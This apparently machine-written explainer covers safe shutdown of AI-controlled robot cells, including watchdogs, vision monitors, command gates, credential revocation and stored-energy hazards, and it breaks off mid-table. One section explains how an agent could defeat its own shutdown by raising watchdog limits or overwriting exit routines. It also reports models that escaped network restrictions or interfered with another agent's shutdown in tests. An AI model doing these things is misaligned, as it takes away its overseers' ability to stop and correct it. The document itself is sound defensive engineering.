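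A technician programming the robot may have to work inside the fence. DGUV describes a three-position hand-held enabling switch that lets the arm move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. The arm stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in panic. The usual speed limit for this work is 250 mm/s, so the arm could travel at most about 11 cm in the 0.45 s that the example cell's controller and arm need to stop.

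A missing signal can also trigger a stop. In the example cell, the policy's computer could send the robot controller a short "heartbeat" message every 20 milliseconds, and the controller could stop the arm if no message arrived for 100 milliseconds. During that time, the arm could move up to 100 mm on old instructions. A shorter limit would reduce this movement but would also stop production whenever the network was briefly slow.

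If the policy's computer stops sending signals while the scanner reports an empty cell, the robot controller can follow the exit plan. If the scanner stops sending signals, the arm should stop at once, because the cell can no longer detect whether anyone is there.

A heartbeat also shows only that the program sending it is running. If one part of the software sends heartbeats while another processes camera images, the signal can continue after the image processing has frozen. The program should therefore send a heartbeat only after completing a fresh calculation, though that calculation may still be wrong.

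### AI-based safety monitors

An AI monitor checks camera images of the cell and sends a stop request when it detects a hazard. It could detect hazards that a scanner near the floor cannot, such as somebody leaning over the scan plane or a plate hanging crookedly from the gripper.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built such a monitor in April. At the design stage, the team uses a language model to turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into conditions that software can check, and engineers verify the result. The language model takes no part in stopping the robot. While the robot is working, a smaller vision network detects people, and ordinary program code compares their distance from the robot with fixed limits. The robot slows down if a person is in the outer zone and makes a category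 1 stop if a person is in the inner zone.

The vision software runs independently on two identical low-cost computer boards, and each board monitors the other's heartbeat signal and power supply. The team measured the delay from camera to decision over 10,000 cycles in three scenes: a clearly visible worker, a partly hidden one and a group. The average delay was between 35 and 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The longest was 57.66 milliseconds, in which time a person would walk about 9 cm. These figures exclude the robot's braking time.

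This is fast enough to be useful, and much faster than the 0.3 seconds assumed for the AI step above. But 57.66 milliseconds is the longest delay observed, not a proven maximum, and 10,000 cycles at the average speed take about six minutes.

The researchers also introduced faults deliberately.

| Fault | Time to detect | Distance walked in that time | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 8 cm | 39.6 s |
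| Frozen AI processor | 2 ms | Less than 1 cm | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 6 cm | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 3.2 m | 1.2 s |

The two-second delay for a sensor fault is meant to avoid stops caused by brief interference. The other board can still protect people during the delay, but only if the fault does not affect both boards. A board can take 40 s to restart, and the system has no spare during that time.

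A more serious weakness is that Huang and colleagues' rule for calculating the safe distance has no separate term for how far the person walks while the robot brakes. They multiply the relative speed of person and robot by the delay before the stop signal, then add 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the example arm and the longest measured delay, this gives about 525 mm. But between detection and standstill, the person would walk 732 mm and the arm would move 308 mm towards them. They could meet even if they were just over a metre apart at detection, without any allowance for reach. The rule would not make the example cell safe, although the problem might not show up with a slow robot that stops almost instantly.

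Huang and colleagues present their design as a path towards category 3 and performance level (PL) d, and do not claim full certification. They also do not report how often the monitor misses a person, which is the most important figure if the monitor is the only trigger for a stop. A PL rating would not provide this figure, because it describes dangerous failures of the control system. Both boards can work perfectly while the vision network misses someone crouching behind a pallet. If both run the same network, as the symmetrical design suggests, they are likely to miss the same person.

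The team's more ambitious functions, detecting unfamiliar objects and abnormal behaviour, are less ready for use. They ran on a separate workstation and averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score on one object dataset was 0.45.

### NVIDIA Halos and the muting of other safeguards

NVIDIA sells a more elaborate system, Halos for Robotics. This description relies on the vendor's own account, *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*. One of the system's designs, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around a building. An AI perception system tracks people and vehicles and reports events, such as somebody entering a loading area. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data. Another component combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive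 too late. The final decision comes from a *finite state machine*, a program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. It runs on a safety processor that has its own power supply and clock and is physically isolated from the main AI computer.

This is a sensible division of work, because engineers can check a small state machine much more thoroughly than a neural network. The isolated processor would also keep running if the AI software crashed. But the state machine can act only on the events it receives, so if the perception system misses a person and the monitor notices nothing unusual, it will apply its rules correctly to wrong information. NVIDIA describes the safety processor as capable of SIL 3, one grade above SIL 2, but this rating does not cover the AI's ability to recognise people. In this account, NVIDIA gives no response time or miss rate for the complete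 system.

Besides requesting a stop, Halos can temporarily mute an automated forklift's onboard safety system. In NVIDIA's example, the forklift loads a trailer, where its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles and repeatedly slow or stop it. Halos mutes the safety system when the cameras show no workers in the loading area and the forklift is inside the trailer. It restores the system if a worker appears or the camera images deteriorate. NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, has inspected the safety concept.

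The productivity problem is real, and muting may well solve it, but muting also removes the backup for the AI's mistakes. When the AI serves only as an additional monitor, the scanner can still stop the arm if the AI misses a person. While the scanner is muted, the AI is in effect the only trigger, so a person it misses has no automatic protection from either system.

A high success rate is not enough for that role. Suppose people enter the example cell ten times a day and an AI monitor detects 99% of them. It would miss somebody every ten days on average, or about every 1,000 days if it detected 99.99%. Errors may also cluster, so that the monitor misses a worker in unusual clothing or poor light on every visit. A conventional scanner has blind spots too, but its maker can specify the size of object it detects at a given distance, and the integrator can check this with a test piece.

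The main drawback of an additional AI trigger is unnecessary stops. A monitor that processes 25 images a second and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 would stop the cell about every 67 minutes. Workers who lose that much production may look for a way to bypass the monitor, and perhaps the scanner with it. Requiring several consecutive detections would reduce false alarms but would lengthen the delay before a stop. The monitor could also slow the arm first, which loses less production than a stop and shortens the braking distance if the scanner then detects someone.

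In the example cell, the scanner and gate switch should remain the primary triggers, with their distances calculated as if there were no AI monitor. The monitor can have its own input to the safety controller. It can use this input to request a lower speed or a stop, but it cannot mute a safeguard, delay a stop or restart the arm. If the monitor fails, the cell can keep working.

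## Separating the AI from the machinery

Suppose a technician opens the fence gate and the arm stops with a plate in its gripper. The planning agent on the remote server is still logged in to the cell controller, though, with twelve jobs in its queue and the ability to write to the shared conveyor. It may even respond to the delay by sending plates elsewhere, as the coordinating agent in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory did when a conveyor stopped.

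The stop acted on the motors but did not remove the AI's authority to issue commands. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes an office equivalent, in which stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. The cell needs further measures to block the AI's access to the machinery and deal with both new instructions and those the AI has already sent.

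### Motion that outlasts the model

Ending the AI process may not stop the arm. A policy that works in action chunks sends a list of movements to a buffer (temporary storage). The list stays there until the robot has carried it out, even if the process ends. Fifty movements at 50 per second last one second, so an arm moving at 1 m/s can travel up to a metre after the process ends.

After a model crashes, the arm may keep moving for longer than the policy's usual figures suggest. π0, the policy that Gao and colleagues describe, produces movements in chunks of 50. At 50 movements per second, it normally executes only the first half of a chunk, which takes 0.5 s, before a new chunk replaces the rest. If the robot controller holds the full chunk when the model crashes, no replacement arrives and the arm may carry out all 50 movements, which takes 1 s. At π0's slower rate of 20 movements per second,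 the full chunk lasts 2.5 s instead of the usual 0.8 s, and the example arm could travel 2.5 m in that time if its reach allows. The integrator therefore has to find out which computer stores the unused movements and what it does with them when the model stops responding.

If the listed movements are target positions, the arm normally comes to rest at the last one. If they are speeds, a badly designed controller may keep applying the last speed after the list ends, until something else intervenes.

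The robot controller should discard the remaining movements, which is called flushing the buffer, as soon as somebody withdraws the AI's permission. If the policy crashes, nobody sends a withdrawal, so the controller relies on a watchdog timer, a countdown that each heartbeat from the policy resets. With the 100-millisecond limit suggested earlier, the example arm could travel 350 mm, 100 mm before the watchdog reacts and 250 mm while stopping.

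Flushing the buffer creates another hazard if the policy also controls the gripper, because a movement in a chunk often includes a gripper command along with the arm's target. If the robot controller treats a missing gripper command as "off", it will drop the plate when the AI is cut off. The controller should keep the vacuum on until the exit routine releases the plate.

The job queue causes the same problem over a longer period. If each of the twelve waiting jobs takes five minutes, the cell has an hour of work that needs no further contact with the agent, and ending the agent's process would not cancel any of it.

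### The paths from the AI to the machinery

The example cell has five paths to close.

| Path | What could still happen after the arm stops | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to robot controller | New or stored targets move the arm | Refuse new targets, flush the buffer, use a watchdog in case the policy goes silent |
| Agent to cell controller | The clamp closes or the machining centre starts | Refuse the agent's commands and revoke its login |
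| Agent to shared conveyor | Plates travel to a neighbouring cell | Refuse the agent's commands at the conveyor's own controller and revoke its login there |
| Job queue | Work scheduled before the stop begins | Freeze the queue and require fresh approval for each job |
| Remote server | The agent restarts and logs in again | Disconnect the server from the factory, then disable the agent and its automatic restart |

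The conveyor is easy to miss when disconnecting the agent. It serves several cells, so its controller may have a separate network connection. A technician who unplugs only the example cell's network cable could leave the agent in full control of the conveyor.

Automatic restarts can also undo a shutdown. Server software often relaunches a program that has crashed, since most owners want that. If an operator ends the agent's process, it may start again a few seconds later with the same login. The Financial Express says a reliable kill switch would need to prevent a restart through another process or agent.

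A cell may have paths missing from its drawings, such as a maintenance connection that the robot's supplier left open. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other national agencies, warns of risks from integrations and downstream use as well as from an agent's own components. The integrator should compare the list of paths with the actual network traffic and the accounts on each controller.

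### Approving every command

A *command gate* (distinct from the gate in the fence) is a checkpoint that must approve a command before the machinery acts on it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research that could be used in such a gate. Barak Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16 and wrote the review under that affiliation, so he may have a commercial interest in the separate authorisation layer he recommends.

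In Or's formulation, the gate receives the proposed action, an estimate of the state of the world, the limits in force and evidence about whether the estimate is reliable. It returns one of five decisions: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person. It authorises an action only if every check succeeds. The checks cover the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the availability of a fallback and the audit record.

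Or illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It has a delay of 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and needs a 0.2 m margin, so its stopping distance is:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 m of floor is reliably clear, the gate should refuse the movement, however high the model's confidence. But an outdated map may show more free space than there is. A filter that looks only for harmful instructions will pass "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller may accept the speed because it relies on the same map. The result is what Or calls a *silent failure*, because the system keeps running normally while acting on false information about its surroundings.

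A command gate that relies on that map can fail in the same way. One remedy in the review is to authorise an action only if it would be safe in every state that the uncertain measurements allow. This makes the gate more cautious, but the check still depends on a realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

In a review, Or concludes that no single line of research supplies a complete gate. Safety filters, for example, change a command just enough to keep it within known limits, but they depend on a sound state estimate. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can indicate that the estimate may be wrong, but they cannot choose the right fallback. The review reports no experiment of its own but cites RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots directed by language models, which reduced unsafe execution from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' tests. Even a failure rate of one in 50 would be far too high if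 the gate were the only protection against a moving 20 kg plate.

The gate's simplest check, whether the AI currently has permission to act, is also its most valuable for a shutdown. It does not depend on a camera or a map, and engineers can test a gate much more thoroughly if it makes only this check than if it has to judge the scene. The other checks are useful during normal work, but the shutdown should not depend on them.

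In the example cell, the gate should come after the buffer and check each movement just before the robot controller uses it. If the gate approves a whole chunk before the chunk enters the buffer, the arm can continue for up to a second after the AI loses permission. At 50 movements per second, the gate has 20 milliseconds for each check. If one movement fails, the gate should also reject the rest of the chunk, because the policy computed the later movements assuming the arm would complete the earlier ones.

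Two of Or's proposed measures are useful for testing the timing. The first is the share of invalid commands that lead to an intervention, and the second is the share that lead to one before the machine has committed to the action. If a gate intervenes on 95 of 100 invalid commands but ten of those interventions come too late, it scores 95% on the first measure and 85% on the second. The second matters more for preventing injury. As written, neither formula counts a switch to a fallback as an intervention, so a gate that responded to every invalid command with a prompt safe stop would score zero. Anyone using these measures should add fallbacks to the count.

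### An earlier gate based on tickets

The idea of checking commands at the motor predates the current interest in AI agents. In 2018, Haas, Ulz and Steger proposed a version to stop attackers from injecting false commands, in *Secured Action Authorization for Industrial Mobile Robots*. The robot's central computer first checks whether a command is plausible. For instance, the gripper must be empty and the wheels stationary before the robot picks up a product. The computer then checks the sensor data and issues a one-time ticket, which a security chip calculates from the command, a secret key and a counter. A second chip at the motor or gripper repeats the calculation, and the device refuses the command if the results differ.

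This arrangement has the right default, because a command with no valid ticket fails the check. But the security chips are slow, so the device verifies only a random sample of the commands marked as plausible. The mark is part of the incoming message, so an attacker could add it to a false command and hope it isn't sampled.

The design would also need changes before it could separate an AI from its machinery. It can execute an implausible command if a valid signature shows it came from the central server. This may be reasonable when the threat is an outsider, but the AI in the example cell is a legitimate sender whose permission has ended. The tickets also depend on a counter rather than a clock, so an unused ticket issued just before a shutdown could still be valid afterwards. Advancing the counter at the motor when the AI loses permission would cancel that ticket. Haas and colleagues evaluated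 their proposal with a threat analysis, which can expose weaknesses in the logic but does not show how quickly the gate would work on a moving robot.

### Logins and network links

The planning agent can reach the clamp and the conveyor without passing through the command gate at the robot controller. The cell therefore also needs control over the agent's credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) and its network connections.

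The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its central demand that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's process, the organisation may have to restrict network access quickly and disconnect the agent from the infrastructure that runs its model.

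An agent is usually an ordinary program that sends requests to a model and acts on the replies. The model and the program may run on different machines. Cutting the link between them stops new decisions from the model, but the program may still carry out steps it has already received. Cutting the link between the program and the factory protects the machinery from both. In the example cell, factory staff should cut the factory link first, because they can do so without waiting for whoever runs the remote server.

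Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, the minimum necessary permissions and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A separate identity lets the factory revoke the planning agent's access without locking out a technician or a neighbouring cell. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if revocation fails. If the agent's login expires after five minutes, for example, it could still start the conveyor in that time, but not the next morning. But the cell then depends on the service that renews the login, and an outage longer than five minutes would interrupt production.

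Revoking a credential may leave an existing session open. If the conveyor's controller checks the credential only when a connection begins, the agent can keep sending commands until that connection ends. The shutdown therefore has to close open sessions as well as revoke the credential. The NCSC counts authenticated sessions, along with keys and other credentials, as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the range of systems it could affect.

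The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, which would suit the example cell well. This intermediary adds the login for the clamp or the conveyor to each approved request, so the agent never holds it. When the factory shuts down the proxy, the agent loses access to both machines, provided that neither controller accepts connections by another route.

The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones. Its four-level scale runs from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model hosted locally. The learned policy in the example cell could meet the strictest level, but the planning agent could not, because it runs on a remote server. The factory could still limit the agent to one connection through the proxy.

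The NCSC expects formal guidance to replace this interim advice. The advice is written for computer systems in general, so a factory has to add the physical timing. Revoking a login within ten seconds might be quick for an office network but is far too slow for an arm moving at 1 m/s. In the example cell, the command gate and the watchdog deal with the arm, while revocation and disconnection prevent the AI from acting again.

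Not every stop calls for all of these measures. If a technician opens the fence gate to collect a dropped glove, the command gate can block motion without anyone revoking the agent's login. An emergency stop should close every path to hazardous equipment, because the person pressing the button may not know which computer caused the problem. If staff suspect the AI itself, they should also revoke its credentials and disconnect it, without having to prove the suspicion first. Gulf News reports that OpenAI has a similar rule. After its most severe monitoring alerts, the company pauses the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That default is sensible for a cell too, but the cell should pause immediately and staff should investigate afterwards.

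### Which measures fail closed

When a measure breaks down, it *fails closed* if it blocks the AI's commands and *fails open* if it lets them through. The same measure can fail either way, depending on how the integrator builds it.

| Measure | What happens if it breaks | How to make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Command gate | Fails closed if each command needs its approval; fails open if it can only veto | Have the robot controller reject commands without approval |
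| Watchdog timer | Stops the arm if heartbeats cease; fails open if the timer itself freezes | Run the timer on the safety controller, which checks itself |
| Buffer flush | Fails open, because the stored movements remain | Give every movement an expiry time |
| Credential revocation | Fails open, because the old login still works | Use short-lived credentials and close open sessions |
| Network disconnect | Fails closed if a relay needs power to maintain the link; fails open if it depends on a software command | Use the relay and monitor its contacts for welding |

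Flushing and revocation both have to be triggered at the moment of shutdown, so if the triggering message is lost, the AI keeps its access. Expiry times avoid this problem because permission ends unless something renews it, but they require the computers involved to agree on the time. A robot controller whose clock is two seconds behind would accept movements for two seconds after they should have expired.

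A physical disconnect is the easiest of these measures to inspect, since a technician can see that a cable is unplugged. But it does not cancel movements already in the robot controller or jobs already in the cell controller. Those need an expiry time or a flush on the machinery's side of the disconnect.

Neither the robot controller nor the vacuum pump may depend on the connection that the shutdown cuts, so that the robot does not drop the plate when the system fails closed.

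### Keeping the shutdown out of the AI's reach

An AI that can change the command gate's rules or the watchdog's time limit can defeat the shutdown, even if it isn't hostile. For example, a planning agent with permission to adjust settings to increase production might find that the watchdog causes frequent short stops and raise the time limit from 100 milliseconds to two seconds. Output would improve, and people might not notice the longer delay until the policy crashed.

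There is also evidence that AI systems sometimes get past controls placed around them. According to Gulf News, OpenAI has acknowledged that in July some of its models got round restrictions on internet access in a cybersecurity test. They broke into part of the company's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were research models with reduced safeguards, so the incident does not show that a factory scheduling agent would do the same, but it illustrates why restricting network access in software is a weaker control than unplugging the cable. In September, according to the Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues reported that AI models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled experiments and do not establish how deployed systems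 would behave.

The example cell's original design has a flaw of this kind. The planning agent can write to the cell controller, which holds the exit routines for the clamp and the conveyor. If its access covers the controller's whole memory, the agent could overwrite the routines that are supposed to take over when it loses permission. The integrator should restrict the agent to a few job entries, such as the part number, the quantity and the destination. Changing the controller's program should require a technician at the cabinet with a physical key.

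The same rule applies to the safety controller, the command gate, the network equipment and the service that issues credentials. If that service runs on the agent's server under the same administrator account, an agent with access to the account could issue itself a new login after the factory revoked the old one. The factory should run the service separately. The agent can still read the cell's status, so it can stop scheduling work when the cell has shut down, but it should not be able to change that status.

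### Losing the component that understands the scene

An engineer might object that cutting off the AI removes the only component that can interpret what is happening. The scanner detects that something has entered the cell, but not whether a plate has caught on the machine door or a technician's sleeve is trapped underneath it. The policy's cameras might show either, and a stored exit routine could make the situation worse by continuing regardless.

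Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This is an opinion piece, mainly about robots in homes and hospitals, where such zones would be hard to define. The argument is easier to apply to a fenced cell, where the machine, the stand and the arm's base stay in the same place.

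The objection also assumes that the AI understands the scene correctly when somebody decides to cut it off. A misreading of the scene may be the reason for the shutdown, and in a silent failure neither the AI's confidence nor its continued operation would reveal the mistake.

The cameras can stay on after the AI loses its authority, and their images can still go to a technician's screen. The AI can also receive the images through a one-way network device, and a separate display can show the technician the AI's interpretation. If the AI reports a trapped sleeve, the technician can look and decide what to do. A vision monitor independent of the policy could also send the safety controller a request to change a set-down to a hold, and neither arrangement lets the AI move anything.

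The objection is much stronger for tasks that have no fixed exit, such as Eide and Holt's example of moving a patient, where finishing safely may depend on understanding the patient's position in detail. A robot doing such a task needs a trained person close enough to take over, or its task must be limited to positions from which a simpler controller can finish. The example cell takes the second approach by keeping the stand empty and restricting where the policy may move the arm. This rules out some efficient routes, so a few plates may take longer to load.

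## Containing what a stop leaves behind

After the example arm has stopped and the command gate is rejecting everything the AI sends, a 20 kg plate may still be hanging from the gripper. The clamp still holds compressed air, the motor drives hold an electrical charge, and the conveyor may be bringing the next plate. Somebody has to keep these hazards from injuring people or disrupting the neighbouring cells until a technician can deal with them.

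### Held loads

At 1.5 m, the plate's potential energy is 20 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1.5 m, or about 294 joules. If an impact stops the plate within 10 mm, the average force is about 30 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of three tonnes. The fall takes 0.55 s, which is too short for somebody underneath to get clear. If the gripper releases the plate while the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the plate travels about 55 cm forward as it falls, so the area to keep clear extends beyond the arm's path.

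A power cut stops the vacuum pump. A check valve, which lets air flow only towards the pump, keeps air from rushing back to the suction cups. Some air still leaks in around the edges of the cups, but a reservoir, an evacuated tank on the gripper's side of the valve, slows the loss of vacuum.

If the cups can hold twice the plate's weight at 60 kilopascals below atmospheric pressure, they drop the plate when half of that vacuum is lost. If the cups and hoses contain 0.5 litres and 0.02 litres of outside air leak in each second, this takes about 7 seconds, less than the 10 seconds the exit plan allows for setting the plate down. Adding a 5-litre reservoir extends the time to about 80 seconds.

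The reservoir only delays the plate's fall. A mechanical catch, such as a pair of spring-loaded hooks that close under the plate's edges, can hold the plate for as long as necessary without power. The hooks would get in the way when the arm lays the plate flat in the fixture, so the arm has to open them just before then. For those few seconds, the plate depends on the vacuum again.

### Falling axes

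OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can make an arm drop onto a worker. Electric arms and machine tools usually have spring-applied brakes, which an electromagnet holds open against a spring. When the power fails, the spring closes the brake.

Suppose the spindle head of the machining centre hangs on a vertical axis without a counterweight, and its brake takes 0.1 s to engage. If the head is stationary when the power fails, it can fall up to ½ × 9.81 m/s² × (0.1 s)² ≈ 49 mm before the brake grips, which is enough to crush a hand between the cutter and the plate. The head is then moving at nearly 1 m/s, and a brake strong enough to hold twice its weight would let it fall another 49 mm before it stopped.

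In a controlled stop, the drive can keep the head from dropping by supporting it until the brake has closed. It can't do this in a power cut, so a counterweight is useful on an axis that people reach under. For longer work, a technician should put a solid prop beneath the head, because a worn or oily brake may slip.

### Air, electricity, heat and fluids

The clamp in the machining centre should keep its electricity and compressed air after the safety controller stops the arm. If the air supply fails, a check valve at the clamp's cylinder can trap the pressure. At 6 bar, a cylinder with a 50 mm bore pushes with about 1,200 newtons, roughly six times the plate's weight. A spring-closed clamp holds without air but needs a manual release.

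The check valve also creates a hazard for whoever repairs the clamp. The gauge on the main air line can read zero while the cylinder is still under pressure. Loosening the wrong hose could then release the plate, and OSHA lists injuries from whipping hoses. The cylinder therefore needs its own gauge and a bleed valve that a technician can operate from a safe position.

The capacitors in the motor drives stay charged after the mains supply is off. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor at 560 volts holds about 157 joules, just over half the energy of the raised plate. If a 100-kilohm resistor drains it, the voltage takes nearly four minutes to fall to 60 volts. An electrician who opens the cabinet straight after a stop could receive a fatal shock. The cabinet therefore needs a warning that gives the waiting time, and the electrician should measure the voltage before touching anything.

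The coolant should keep flowing until the spindle has stopped, because a dry cutter can overheat, and the extraction fan should run a little longer to clear the mist. If a coolant hose has burst, though, the pump should stop at once, before the floor becomes slippery. A hydraulic pump should also stop at once if its hose bursts, because hydraulic fluid can be flammable or toxic.

### Freeing a trapped person

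An arm can stop while it is pressing someone against a machine. The brakes then hold the arm in place, which keeps the person trapped.

In a workplace death summarized by Michigan State University, a robot pushed a man against the open dies of a press. His coworkers called emergency services. When the police arrived, another employee told them that moving the robot with its teach pendant required a code, which only the victim knew on that shift. Somebody from another shift had to come and move the robot. A faster release may have made no difference to this man, but a rescue should not depend on a code that only one person present knows.

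In the example cell, rescuers need to be able to release each joint's brake by hand, without mains power or a password. They should support the arm first, since releasing a brake can let the arm fall on the person they are trying to help. Several people on every shift should know the procedure. The automatic set-down routine must stay off during a rescue.

The fence can also trap people. DGUV calls for an escape release that opens the door from the inside wherever somebody could be trapped. Its guide compares two kinds of electromagnetic door lock. One opens in a power failure, which lets people out but could also let them in while a machine is still slowing to a stop. The other stays locked and needs an emergency release. The example cell could use the second kind, with a release on both sides, since the spindle may take several seconds to stop.

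### How hazards reach neighbouring cells

A stopped cell obstructs the machines around it. If a plate arrives every five minutes and the conveyor has space for six in front of the cell, the queue is full after half an hour. If the conveyor keeps running, the next plate pushes into the queue and may knock one onto the floor.

The conveyor should release a plate only while the cell is sending a "ready" signal. If the cell loses power, the signal disappears and the feed stops. The machines further up the line need the same arrangement, or plates will pile up somewhere else.

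Large linked systems can extend through whole production halls, and DGUV suggests dividing them at buffer stores or rework stations. A buffer gives the neighbouring machines time to finish their work, but the robot that fills it keeps moving. Michigan State University describes a death involving such a robot on an assembly line that stopped often. Parts could collect on a buffer rack during a hold-up further down the line, and coworkers said the robot had problems when the sensors did not detect a part on the rack. A technician may see a stopped line and still be within reach of a robot that can move again when a sensor signal changes.

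OSHA notes that the working areas of different robots may also overlap, so one robot can hit a worker who is repairing another. Stopping only the broken robot does not protect that worker from the other one.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. The fullest account is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan on several motions in her husband's lawsuit.

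The plant's line made trailer hitches in six zones, with retractable walls between them. A robot from zone 130 placed hitches in fixtures in zone 140, other robots welded them there, and a robot from zone 150 took them away. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept running.

Both sides in the lawsuit agreed on the most likely course of events. The zone 150 robot reached over the lowered wall for a misaligned hitch, failed to pull it out and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150, then climbed over the wall into zone 140 with the robot's teach pendant. The safety procedure required her to leave zone 150 and enter zone 140 through its own door. Because she did not, zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down. The wall she climbed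 had not risen either, because the jammed robot lay across it. A zone 130 robot then brought in another hitch and crushed her head, and the welding robots burned her face when they tried to weld the new part.

It is less clear why the zone 130 robot came in. According to the court, it appears that Holbrook had moved the zone 150 robot out of the way and that the sensors then wrongly registered a fixture as empty. A hitch shifting by only 4 mm was enough to cause this error. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, which does not name Holbrook but closely matches her death, reports that the zone 150 robot was still in zone 140 when the zone 130 robot entered, although the programming was supposed to prevent both from being there at once. This suggests that the interlock between the robots failed as well as the fixture sensors.

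Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reported that Holbrook's husband blamed a malfunctioning robot in his lawsuit. He later argued that the line should always have shut down completely when anyone opened a door. Within hours of her death, a change to the program did roughly that by merging at least zones 130, 140 and 150 into one.

The court did not decide whether the original program was defective. It rejected the separate negligence claim because Michigan law treats such a program as a product or part of its design. It dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line, but let the product-liability claims continue against Prodomax, which had built it. The wall stood only 94 cm above a platform in zone 150. Prodomax argued that it could not have foreseen anyone climbing the wall, but the court disagreed because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that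 the lowered walls were there to prevent climbing.

Michigan's workplace-safety regulator issued one serious citation, for failing to use lockout, according to Michigan State University. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports a proposed fine of $7,000 and the inspectors' view that a lockout device could have halted the machine. That depends on where the lock was, because a lock on the door of zone 150, which the worker used, would have left the robot in zone 130 running.

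DGUV advises using a risk assessment of the whole system to determine which neighbouring machines each door stops. For the example cell, the integrator should include every machine that can reach anywhere a person might stand, even if the person is not supposed to be there. A barrier meant to make a wider stop unnecessary has to work when a robot has jammed across it.

### Faults that spread through software

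Suppose the factory has twelve cells like the example, all running the same learned policy. An update makes the policy grip some plates too close to the edge, and one cell drops a plate. Repairing that cell's gripper and restarting the cell would leave the fault in all twelve. Cells can therefore fail in the same way on the same day even if they are at opposite ends of the building with no conveyor between them.

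Installing an update in one cell first is the usual precaution, and a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. If the update causes one drop in 2,000 plates and a cell loads 288 plates a day, a one-day trial has an 87% chance of seeing no drops. A one-week trial would still miss the fault more than a third of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about three weeks. If the factory had updated every cell on the first day, it could expect between one and two drops a day.

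A trial in one cell also misses faults that depend on conditions in other cells, such as different lighting. The factory should therefore keep the previous version ready and limit how many cells change version at once.

The planning agent can spread a problem even when its software has no fault. If it treats the stopped cell as lost capacity, it may send the waiting plates to a neighbouring cell. That cell might put the extra plates on the stand it keeps empty for its exit plan, leaving nowhere to set down a plate in its own emergency. If oily or warped plates caused the first stop, the agent would also be sending the cause to the next cell.

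The shared conveyor's controller should accept only routes that engineers have approved for a stop, with a limit on the number of plates. Revoking the agent's credentials blocks further changes, but staff still have to check where it has already sent things.

### Dividing the network into zones

IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, describes a way to limit this kind of spread. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into *zones* and define every connection between zones as a *conduit*. Each conduit carries only the messages that the work requires. A possible arrangement for the example cell is:

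| Zone | Equipment | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety controller, scanner, gate switches | Receives heartbeats and stop requests, sends stop signals and status |
| Cell control | Robot controller with its command gate, cell controller, machining centre | Receives motion targets from the policy and job entries through the proxy |
| Local AI | Policy's computer and cameras | Sends targets and heartbeats, receives approved updates |
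| Conveyor | Shared conveyor's controller | Receives "ready" signals and approved transfers |
| Remote | Planning agent's server | Reads status, sends job entries through the proxy |

If the computer running the policy starts sending strange messages, staff can close its conduits without disconnecting the scanner or the vacuum pump's controls. Each neighbouring cell should have its own control and AI zones, so that a compromised computer in one cell cannot connect directly to a robot controller in another.

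The standard grades protection from security level 1, for accidental or casual violations, to level 4, for attackers with extensive resources. These levels are useful against intruders, but a badly trained policy can pass these protections because its update has a valid signature and arrives through the approved conduit, and its unsafe targets have the correct format. The zones can limit where the policy's commands go, but the command gate and staged updates have to handle the unsafe commands themselves.

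The integrator can choose the boundary by starting with a hazard and tracing what could make it worse. For the hanging plate, this includes the arm, the gripper's vacuum supply and any neighbouring robot that can hit the plate. For a faulty policy, it includes every computer that runs the same version and the server that distributes it. The two boundaries will rarely match, so a factory needs a plan of the floor and another of the network. It should also check what the zones share, since two cells with separate networks may still depend on one air compressor.

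### One cell, one line or every cell

Suppose the twelve cells stand in three lines of four, and each cell loads twelve plates an hour. The table compares three sizes of stop.

| What stops | When it is suitable | What may still be dangerous | Plates lost in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
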